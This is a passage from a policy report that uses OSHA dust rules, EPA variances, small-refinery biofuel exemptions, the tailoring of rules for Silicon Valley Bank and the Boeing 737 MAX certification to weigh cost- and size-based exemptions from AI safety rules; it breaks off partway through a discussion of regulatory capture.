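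The main reason was that mills were replacing their old machines anyway. The new machines were faster and easier to enclose, so the mills could control dust and raise output with the same investment. The forecast had assumed mills would mostly add ventilation to their existing equipment.

Some of the saving may reflect how costs were counted. If a mill bought a machine partly to meet the standard and partly to compete with imports, nobody can say exactly how much of the price was due to regulation. The fall in disease is also hard to attribute entirely to the standard, because the industry was shrinking and employing fewer people in the dustiest jobs.

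Still, the case is good evidence against taking early claims of unaffordability at face value. People who estimate a rule's cost tend to price the methods they know, and firms look for cheaper ones once they have to comply. This could easily happen with AI safeguards such as misuse filters, since developers have strong reasons to make any computation cheaper. It is less likely with a safeguard whose main burden is delay. We also can't tell from one standard how often forecasts are too high, and the brass and bronze ingot makers persuaded a court that OSHA had not proved its rule affordable.

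### The quarry that couldn't pay

*EPA v. National Crushed Stone Assn*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in December 1980, concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) 1977 limits on what coal mines, stone quarries, and sand and gravel pits could discharge into rivers. A plant could apply for a variance, or individual exception, if its circumstances were fundamentally different from those EPA had considered when it set the limits. EPA would not grant one just because the owner couldn't afford to comply.

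EPA can grant a variance for unusual costs but not for a lack of money. Suppose it expects treatment equipment to cost each quarry $1 million. A quarry that would have to spend $3 million because it sits on difficult ground might qualify, but one facing the expected $1 million with only $200,000 in the bank would not.

A federal appeals court thought this was too strict and ordered EPA to consider a plant's economic capability. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

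Their reasoning depended on the two stages of the Clean Water Act. By 1977, plants had to use the "best practicable" technology, which EPA based on what the better plants in each industry were already doing. Stricter limits would follow in the 1980s. Congress expressly allowed EPA to relax the later limits for an owner who couldn't meet their cost, provided the owner did as much as it could afford and made "reasonable further progress" towards eliminating pollution. It made no such allowance for the first stage.

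The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's assumption that the milder first-stage limits should allow at least as much flexibility for affordability as the stricter later ones. The first stage set a minimum that every plant had to meet, and relaxing it for the financially weakest plants would have defeated its purpose. Congress had expected some plants to close as a result, and it offered small businesses loans to help them comply, not exemptions.

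An AI regulator could likewise make good practice its minimum, as British inspectors do, and consider a developer's finances only when deciding whether to require more. The loans also show that a government can help a small firm without letting it pollute more. But a two-stage arrangement works only if the minimum is high enough. Congress was willing to consider finances at the second stage because every plant would already have cut its pollution substantially.

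### The exemption for small refineries

The Renewable Fuel Standard is an energy rule that also helps farmers. It requires refiners to blend biofuels such as ethanol into petrol and diesel, or to buy credits from companies that do. Each credit, called a RIN, represents roughly a gallon of ethanol. Exemptions from the standard are better evidence of what happens when a firm can escape a rule by proving hardship than of how much danger a safety regulator should tolerate, because an exempt refinery sells less biofuel but is no more likely to have an accident.

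Congress exempted all small refineries from the Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) until 2011. Since then, a small refinery has been able to ask EPA to extend its exemption because of "disproportionate economic hardship". A refinery counts as small if it processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) points out that the size of the company that owns the refinery is irrelevant, and that large multinationals own many small refineries.

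A company with five refineries that each process 70,000 barrels a day can therefore apply for five exemptions, although it processes 350,000 barrels in all. A company whose only refinery processes 80,000 can't apply for any. The revenue tests in the American state AI laws avoid this by including affiliates' revenue.

On 31 August 2026, EPA granted exemptions to refineries owned by some very large companies. It gave Chevron's refinery in Salt Lake City a full exemption for 2025, and gave refineries owned by Marathon and Phillips 66 half exemptions. HF Sinclair applied for five refineries and got one full exemption and two half exemptions. According to OPIS's *API, Ethanol Majors Reach Legislative Deal on E15 Access, SREs*, several of the larger refining companies had received separate waivers for smaller plants in earlier years.

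Measuring size by refinery rather than by owner can be defended, because a small refinery may have higher costs per barrel whoever owns it, and a large owner may close it if it loses money. But a large owner can raise money more easily than an independent refiner can, so a hardship test that ignores the owner leaves out much of what determines whether the refinery can pay.

### How the exemptions rose and fell

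Congress did not define "disproportionate economic hardship", and officials have repeatedly changed their minds about it. In 2009 the Department of Energy found that no small refinery would suffer such hardship, because any refinery could buy credits in a competitive market. A Senate committee then told the department to redo the study and ask small refineries for their views. The second study, in 2011, found hardship at 14 small refineries.

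The department scored each refinery on whether the rule affected it more than other refineries and whether the rule threatened its viability. At first, a refinery generally had to score badly on both to qualify for relief. Congressional reports in 2015 and 2016 called for relief on the basis of either score. EPA then gave full exemptions to refineries for which the department had recommended only half exemptions.

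The change had a large effect. Growth Energy's *Small Refinery Exemptions (SREs) under the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2025), a fact sheet from an ethanol trade group, shows that exemptions rose from 7 for 2015, covering 290 million credits, to 35 for 2017, covering 1.82 billion. Most of this growth came under the first Trump administration.

Under President Biden, EPA rejected 105 petitions in 2022 and 26 in 2023. It had concluded that all refiners pay the same price for credits and recover it by charging more for fuel, so no refinery suffered disproportionate hardship. In 2024 a federal appeals court overturned the 2022 rejections. It held that EPA had considered only compliance costs and not the refineries' wider economic position, and had not shown that each refinery recovered its costs.

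The Supreme Court had already made exemptions easier to obtain in *HollyFrontier v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021). Three refineries had let their exemptions lapse and later asked for "extensions", and a lower court had ruled that EPA can't extend an exemption that has lapsed. After the lower court's ruling, refineries applied for exemptions for years long past, apparently to fill the gaps in their records. Zimmerman's *RFA Pleased Gap Year Petitions Being Denied* reports that EPA refused 54 of these petitions.

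The Supreme Court reversed the lower court, 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people can get an extension after a deadline has passed, and that Congress had let refineries apply "at any time". The majority's reading allows a refinery to regain a lapsed exemption in any bad year. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that only an exemption still in force could be extended. Under her reading, a refinery could not become exempt again once it had complied, so the number of exempt refineries could only have fallen.

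The second Trump administration went back to relying on the Energy Department's scores. EPA's *August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025) cleared most of the backlog, including 93 petitions it had refused in 2022 and 2023. EPA then decided three more rounds, one in November 2025 (EPA, 2025; breakdown in DTN's *EPA Grants RFS Small-Refinery Exemptions*, 2025), a small one on 3 August 2026 (EPA, 2026), and the largest single-year round on 31 August 2026.

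| Decision date | Petitions | Full exemptions | Half exemptions | Refused or ineligible | Credits waived (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 35 | 5,340 |
| 7 November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 740 |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 160 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 5 | 1,760 |
| **Total** | **231** | **84** | **102** | **45** | **8,000** |

EPA granted about four out of five petitions in full or in part, after rejecting every one in 2022. The total of 8 billion credits overstates the effect on the fuel market, because when a refinery had already complied, EPA returned the credits it had used. Many of those from earlier years had probably expired by then and were worthless.

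EPA reversed its decisions on the same petitions for the same years because of new officials and court rulings. Refineries' finances changed too little over this period to explain the reversals. OSHA also faced lawsuits over feasibility, but the courts asked it to defend one judgement about each industry, using evidence that unions and employers could both examine. EPA judges each refinery separately and withholds the details because the refineries claim them as confidential business information. If an AI regulator let each developer seek an exemption by claiming it could not afford to comply, outsiders would have the same trouble checking the claims, and the regulator's decision might depend as much on election results as on the developer's finances.

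The scoring can also reward a lack of preparation. Among other factors, the Energy Department considers whether a refinery can blend biofuels itself, so a refinery that never invested in blending equipment may look more deserving than one that did. The *Hodgson* court, by contrast, was willing to let such a laggard fail. Some refineries may have had good reasons not to invest, such as local customers who wouldn't buy blended fuel, and the department considers that too.

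### Who pays for an exemption

If EPA was right that refiners generally recover the cost of credits, an exemption is closer to a subsidy than to relief. Suppose credits add 5 cents to the cost of each gallon of fuel and the market price rises by 5 cents. A refinery that has to buy credits is no better or worse off, while an exempt refinery that sells 600 million gallons at the higher price gains $30 million a year.

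EPA still believes that refineries nationally recover their compliance costs through the prices they charge, and a court has accepted that this is generally true. But EPA lacks the local price data to prove it for each small refinery. Given that uncertainty, EPA chose to favour the refinery by using Energy Department scores that assume refineries recover none of the cost, which it concedes probably overstates the burden. In an AI safety rule, the same choice would excuse a developer whenever the regulator couldn't prove that the developer had enough money to comply.

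Other refiners may also have to make up the difference. In October 2026, EPA proposed adding all the biofuel it had waived for 2025 to the 2026 and 2027 requirements (Cavale, 2026, *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions*). EPA had already allowed for some exemptions when it set the requirements, so the amount still to be reallocated is 770 million credits, according to EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan* (2026).

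For example, if refiners sell 100 billion gallons of fuel a year and must include 10 billion gallons of biofuel, the required share is 10%. If refineries that sell 10 billion of those gallons become exempt, the others can still reach the total by blending about 11.1% (10 ÷ 90). The exemption then costs competitors money but leaves the amount of biofuel unchanged.

Safety can't be reallocated like this, because a safeguard usually covers only the model it is attached to. A gallon of ethanol from one refiner replaces a gallon from another, but if a small AI developer leaves out its misuse filters, Google can't compensate by adding more to its own model. An exemption from a safety requirement therefore leaves somebody exposed to the danger who may have no connection with the developer.

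### The fight over whose size counts

In May 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would limit relief to companies processing no more than 75,000 barrels a day across all their refineries. It would cut those companies' requirements by 75% from 2028 and stop EPA from shifting the burden to others, according to Argus Media's *US Senate farm bill targets E15, SRE reform* (2026). The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main oil industry lobby, supported these changes. API's *Year-Round E15 and Small Refinery Exemption Reform* argues that a company-wide test would stop larger companies from qualifying through individual plants.

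A coalition representing medium-sized refiners objected that such proposals might suit the world's largest oil companies but would "force mid-size, independent American refiners out of business" (E&E News, *Potential deal emerges to settle disputes on E15*). API opposed a Senate version that would have widened the exemption instead. A compromise released in December reportedly leaves the exemption process unchanged (AgWired, *Farm Bill Compromise Includes E15*, 2026).

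Each side can accuse the other of capture, because medium-sized companies gain from their exemptions and their largest competitors would gain if those exemptions ended. The exemptions resemble Stigler's example of the 1959 oil import quotas, which also favoured small refineries. There is good evidence that refiners tried to influence the rules, and the Energy Department found hardship after being instructed to consult them. But Carpenter and Moss would also require an account of the public interest before calling this capture. That is hard to give here because many economists regard the biofuel requirement as a favour to corn growers, so waiving part of it may harm ethanol producers without harming the public.

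The company-wide test is still the better measure of ability to pay, even though the largest oil companies want it.

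## Bank rules tailored to size, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

American banking rules get stricter as banks get bigger, mainly because a big bank's failure hurts more people outside the bank. Size is therefore a rough measure of the danger a bank poses, as well as of what it can afford. In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose chief executive had lobbied for looser rules, failed in March 2023. Officials still disagree about whether the relaxed rules contributed.

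### Why bigger banks face stricter rules

Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, explained the reasoning to a Senate committee in *Application of Enhanced Prudential Standards to Bank Holding Companies* (2015). If a large bank fails, borrowers across a region may lose access to credit, and the trouble can spread through the financial system. Smaller banks pose no such risk, he said, although they can suffer when a crisis starts elsewhere.

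Tarullo also thought some rules burdened smaller banks too much for the good they did. The Fed's stress tests estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession, and they require each bank to gather data in the Fed's format and run the Fed's scenarios through its own models. He called this "a considerable challenge" for a bank with $60 billion or $70 billion in assets, and said the Fed learned relatively little from testing banks of that size. Community banks, with up to $10 billion in assets, had to spend effort complying with the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money, although the rule addressed a problem found mostly at large banks.

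Tarullo gave no figures, but much of this cost is fixed, so it burdens smaller banks more. Sam Peltzman observed that many smaller banks left the business after 2010, which fits this pattern, though other pressures on small banks may also have contributed.

Even in banking, size is only a rough guide to danger. In 2015 the Fed gave its closest supervision to two banks that mainly process transactions and hold securities for others, but not to three regional banks with larger balance sheets. Tarullo said this was because more of the financial system depended on the two smaller banks' services.

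Size is a much worse guide to risk for AI developers than for banks, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The nearest equivalent to a bank's assets is probably the computing power used to train a model. Exempting developers by revenue, as California's SB 53 does below $500 million, is more like regulating banks by their income.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

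After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to set stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These included standards for capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly sell to repay depositors) and stress tests. The Fed added a stricter tier for banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign assets, and reserved the strictest rules for eight banks that matter to the global financial system.

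Critics thought the $50 billion line was too low. Kini (2015) told a House committee that a bank does not become a danger to the financial system by growing from $49 billion to $51 billion, and that the line had not changed as the economy grew. According to *Senate Banking on Systemic Importance of U.S. BHCs*, a summary by the securities industry association SIFMA, Senate Banking Committee chair Richard Shelby called the line "arbitrary" and argued that it burdened banks that lend mostly to small businesses and local communities. *What We're Reading in Financial Regulatory Reform, April 3*, by Klein, Dash and colleagues, reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, recommended raising the line to $250 billion and giving regulators more discretion. But Better Markets (2015), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, warned that a Senate bill to loosen the rules would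 open "dangerous loopholes".

SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, was among those who wanted relief. The Senate Banking Committee included his statement in the record of its March 2015 hearing on the subject. According to Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Bank's President Pressed Lawmakers for Weaker Banking Regulations* (2023), Becker pointed to the "low risk profile of our activities and business model". SVB was then still below $50 billion, so he was asking Congress to spare it from rules it would face if it kept growing.

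Tarullo also thought the $50 billion threshold might be worth raising, but he said it would be "very ill-advised" to stop regulators from demanding more of particular banks where a risk became a concern. He saw a good reason for Congress to write such thresholds into law. As memories of a crisis fade, supervisors may relax in ways the public can't easily see, whereas changing a statute requires a public debate.

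After that debate, Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act in 2018. It raised the line from $50 billion to $250 billion but let the Fed apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. If the line had risen by 5% a year from 2010, it would have reached only about $74 billion by 2018, so the increase was far more than an adjustment for growth.

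The Fed used its discretion in the "tailoring" rule of 2019, which sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. Most of those with less than $250 billion went into Category IV, which has the lightest requirements. The Fed and the other banking agencies also stopped applying some of the strictest capital and liquidity rules to banks merely because they had $10 billion in foreign exposure. This change mattered more for SVB than the $250 billion line, which SVB never reached.

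Becker's lobbying is good evidence of intent and action, two of the things Carpenter and Moss require to call something capture. Showing that SVB caused an appreciable part of the change is much harder, since a Fed governor and a think tank had also argued for a higher threshold and an elected Congress voted for it. The 2019 rule would be a better example for a critic because an agency gave more relief than Congress had required, but the critic would still have to show that the banks caused that relief.

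### What SVB escaped and what came late

SVB's customers were mostly technology companies backed by venture capital. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of its customers' money into bonds. In 2022, the bonds lost value as interest rates rose, and customers withdrew cash as the technology sector slowed. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and would raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

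About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Most of that money was above the $250,000 limit for federal deposit insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

The Federal Reserve later compared the rules that applied to SVB with those it would have faced without the changes of 2018 and 2019.

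| Requirement | Without the changes | What applied to SVB |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test run by the Fed | Every year from 2020 | Every two years, starting in 2024 |
| Stress test run by the bank | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis | Full requirement | None until late 2023, then a 70% version |
| Internal test of liquidity | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
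| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Counted against capital | Left out, at the bank's choice |
| Plan for winding up the parent company | Required | Not required |

Some of the gaps came from delay rather than exemption. SVB did not move into Category IV until 2021 because the Fed used average assets over four quarters. A bank with $80 billion, $95 billion, $110 billion and $125 billion in successive quarters would average $102.5 billion, so its current assets would already be 25% over the $100 billion threshold when its average crossed it. SVB then had a long transition period, and it failed before its first stress test by the Fed. The state AI laws have a similar weakness because they use a developer's revenue from the previous calendar year.

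The failure also cast doubt on the case for the exemption. Supporters of the 2018 law had argued that banks with less than $250 billion in assets posed little danger to the financial system. But federal officials feared that the run would spread, and they invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect even SVB's uninsured depositors. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that the failure had consequences "not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", as Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports. Officials may have overestimated the danger, but it is hard to call a bank harmless to others when the government feels it has to rescue that bank's depositors.

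### Would the full rules have saved it?

The Fed estimated that SVB would have failed the full liquidity requirement in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. In December 2022 it had about 91% of the liquid assets it would have needed, a shortfall of $8 billion. By February it had 83%, a shortfall of $14 billion. The Yale Program on Financial Stability estimated that SVB had only 75% at the end of 2022, a shortfall of $18 billion, according to Finadium's *YPFS*. The Fed's figure is probably more accurate, because the Fed had the bank's reports to its supervisors, while Yale worked from its public accounts.

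An extra $14 billion would have covered about a third of the withdrawals on 9 March, and a tenth of the two-day total that managers expected. The full requirement would not have stopped the run once it had started, but it might have helped earlier, because SVB would have had to publish its liquidity figures every quarter and test whether it could turn its assets into cash.

The estimate also depends on a threshold that SVB could perhaps have avoided. Bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* explains that the old rules applied the full requirement to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and a reduced version, set at about 70%, to other banks with more than $50 billion in assets. SVB qualified for the full requirement only because of its foreign exposure. The Fed calculated that SVB would have met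 the 70% version due to apply to it in late 2023, and noted that under the old rules SVB might have limited its assets and foreign exposure to stay below the thresholds.

Economists call it bunching when firms hold their size just under a threshold. The Fed's remark shows only that supervisors considered it plausible at SVB. The bank's growth is evidence against bunching on total assets, since it passed the $100 billion line and doubled in size. Foreign exposure is probably easier to hold down than total assets, because a bank can turn away some foreign business without giving up growth at home. A threshold is therefore most vulnerable to bunching when it is based on something a firm can easily change. An AI developer, for example, might shift revenue from one year to another or stop a training run just short of a compute threshold.

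The capital rules would have forced SVB to recognise some of its losses sooner. At the end of 2022, counting the unrealised losses on its available-for-sale bonds would have reduced its capital by $1.9 billion. Its main capital ratio, which compares its highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets, would have fallen from 12.1% to 10.4%. That would still have been well above the 7% SVB needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The rule also ignored losses on bonds that a bank intended to hold until they matured.

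Yet the $1.9 billion is close to the loss that set off the run. Under the older rules, that loss would have reduced SVB's capital ratio gradually during 2022, and the bank might have raised money before its customers became nervous. This seems to be the best argument that tailoring made a difference, though it assumes that managers would have responded sensibly to the lower ratio. But the Fed found that when SVB's own risk measures looked bad, the bank changed the assumptions behind them instead of fixing the problem.

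Stress tests might not have helped either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) points out that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, whereas SVB was hurt by rising rates. SVB's own stress tests could have included a rise in rates, but only if the bank had chosen to test for one. The report also notes that the liquidity requirement treats US government bonds as the safest kind of asset, even if their market price has dropped.

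In April 2023, the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient. That conclusion seems about right, and it is more modest than some later accounts suggest.

### Supervisors who saw the problem and waited

The Fed blamed the failure first on the bank's own managers and directors. Its second and third conclusions were that supervisors had underestimated SVB's weaknesses and had not made the bank fix those they did identify. Supervisors rated its management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021. They noted problems with its handling of interest rates in three successive annual examinations, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. SVB failed before they could finish downgrading its rating.

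Between 2019 and SVB's failure, supervisors sent the bank 54 formal demands for attention, but none required it to deal with its core financial risks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). Many were about processes and governance. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by checking that a developer has published and followed its safety framework without asking whether the filters work.

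In its fourth conclusion, the Fed attributed part of the delay to tailoring. Supervisors did not want to seem to impose large-bank standards on a smaller bank when policymakers wanted lighter regulation. They also felt they needed more evidence than before, and in some cases took no action. If this is correct, the exemption weakened supervision more than its text required, because the 2018 law had left the Fed free to demand more of a bank like SVB, as Tarullo had advised, but staff were reluctant to do so.

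The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, criticised the Fed for blaming the 2018 law. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the banking blog bankregblog, describes the review's conclusions about supervision as its most interesting but also "the most nebulous". A change in supervisors' attitudes is harder to measure than a shortfall in liquid assets.

Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justifies the new review by noting that Fed staff had written the earlier one quickly and with a limited scope. In its first findings, which Bowman presented in September 2026, Starling concluded that staff knew, or should have known, about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, but that a long-standing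 "culture of risk aversion" made it feel safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Starling also concluded that tailoring had not caused the delays. Its second interim review gave staff more credit, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). It found that they had taken substantial action that failed to solve the problems, and it blamed divided authority within the Fed.

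Starling's independence is in doubt. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that Bowman had voted for the 2019 rule. Randal Quarles, the Fed official who designed it, had chaired another Starling report. The senators added that both the Fed and its inspector general had identified tailoring as a contributing cause of the bank's failure. *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Starling's Stephen Scott said the review was about "facts, not politics". The Fed did not release the full report in September, so outsiders could not check the evidence behind Bowman's summary. The 2023 review may also have been biased, since the Fed was judging itself and could put some of the blame on Congress.

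Bowman defended Quarles by noting that he had left as vice chair in October 2021, before the worst of SVB's problems appeared. This is a weak argument, because supervisors can keep the habits an official encouraged after he leaves, and the transition periods in his rules ran until 2024. But even if Starling is right about the delays, it has explained only why supervisors were slow, not whether the full rules would have made SVB hold more capital and cash. The Fed's 2023 estimates are still the best evidence on that question.

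### Tailoring in 2026

The Fed now plans to tighten one of the rules that SVB escaped while loosening others. In March 2026 federal regulators proposed that banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count in their capital most unrealised gains and losses on bonds available for sale, with five years to adjust, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). But the same package would lower overall requirements for high-quality capital. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* gives the Fed's estimates of the reduction as 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the middle categories and 7.8% for smaller banks. Bowman said at the end of November that the Fed expected to finalise the capital rules shortly.

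The Fed also plans to raise the size thresholds above which banks face tougher standards, and to adjust them every five years for inflation and economic growth, Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, names Deutsche Bank's American business and American Express among the main beneficiaries. At the end of November the Fed was still drafting the proposal.

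Bowman argues that a fixed dollar threshold catches more banks over time even when their share of the economy and their risk stay the same, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Some thresholds have not changed in forty years, which she says hurts small banks most. This is a fair reason to index dollar thresholds, but not to raise a compute threshold for AI, which already becomes more lenient as training methods improve.

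Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30%. Examiners must now send the division's leaders a monthly report of any problems they were unsure whether to act on, which could help with the hesitation that both reviews found. If the thresholds rise, however, the Fed will rely more on its examiners, because banks between the old and new thresholds will face looser rules.

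## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification under competitive pressure

In the United States, aircraft makers' own employees do much of the work of deciding whether a new design meets the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used this system to certify the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

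Competition from a more efficient Airbus plane affected how Boeing described the MAX to the FAA, even though no rule allowed Boeing to take less care because of that competition. Boeing's description helped determine how closely the FAA examined the plane and how much training its pilots received.

### Matching the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft, and the head of its commercial division told staff in January 2011 that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched the MAX, a 737 with new engines.

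This history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options. Since Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, the discount would have taken roughly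 7% to 8% of the profit on Southwest's planes.

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the largest possible discount. On those figures, avoiding the discount made financial sense only if doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 2 percentage points. Boeing stood to gain more than the discount, because other airlines wanted cheap training too. But a manager with a target to meet this year may give little weight to a small chance of disaster years later.

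The training goal also affected the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because the feature might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

### An exception on grounds of cost

When a company significantly changes an existing aircraft, the changed parts must meet current rules unless the company qualifies for an exception, such as when compliance would be impractical. The 737's cockpit warnings did not meet the current rule. To comply, Boeing would have needed something like the system on its newer planes, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first.

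In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost was "not commensurate with degree of safety improvement". They also wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted Boeing's argument.

This resembles the British test of gross disproportion, but without that test's extra weight on safety. Boeing's ability to pay was not the issue in either case. The weakness was that Boeing prepared the cost estimates and had a strong interest in making the costs look high. Some experts believe the newer system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

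### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Congress lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a programme it created in 2005, the FAA authorises companies to appoint their own employees to act for the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives.

Boeing proposes how it will show that each part of a design meets the rules, then carries out the tests and analyses. FAA engineers review the results of the tasks the agency has kept. For delegated tasks, a Boeing representative decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. The FAA issues the final certificate and remains responsible for it.

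The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. It at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, but later delegated those too.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, of whom only 24 were engineers, or one for about every 60 representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work. It could not have done the representatives' work itself, and it had trouble even checking it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel of aviation authorities concluded the FAA knew too little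 about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly.

Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new programme put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA, partly to save the agency's time. Boeing also paid and supervised the representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

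### How Boeing described MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, countered this by automatically moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight.

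In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the MCAS flight-control software in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, though no rule specifically required the representatives to do so.

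In June 2013 Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 system. An authorised representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that staff had decided to keep the name, but did not mention the plan to describe the software differently to outsiders.

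In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds, without redoing its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign, although FAA test pilots in another office did know. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. That August, the FAA provisionally approved pilot training without a simulator and expected the training to take about two hours.

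Some representatives noticed the dangers. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 another concern arose about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments after the second warning, but neither concern reached the FAA.

### The crashes and the inquiries

On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the pilots could not recover. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had survived the same problem on that plane because an extra pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it.

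Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, missing information for pilots, a miscalibrated sensor and maintenance failures. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report included too little on the crew's performance. The FAA (2021), in its review of the MAX, listed reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues.

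The House committee faulted Boeing's design, the FAA's oversight and the FAA's actions between the crashes. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only on 13 March 2019, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

A draft FAA review from February 2019 found no breach of the regulations in Boeing's work on MCAS. If that was right, the rules were inadequate, and checking Boeing's compliance more strictly would not have been enough.

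### Influence on the FAA and ordinary error

The committee called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Some of its evidence comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public interest is clear, since passengers need aircraft that meet the safety rules, and Boeing's documents show that staff intended to limit scrutiny and training.

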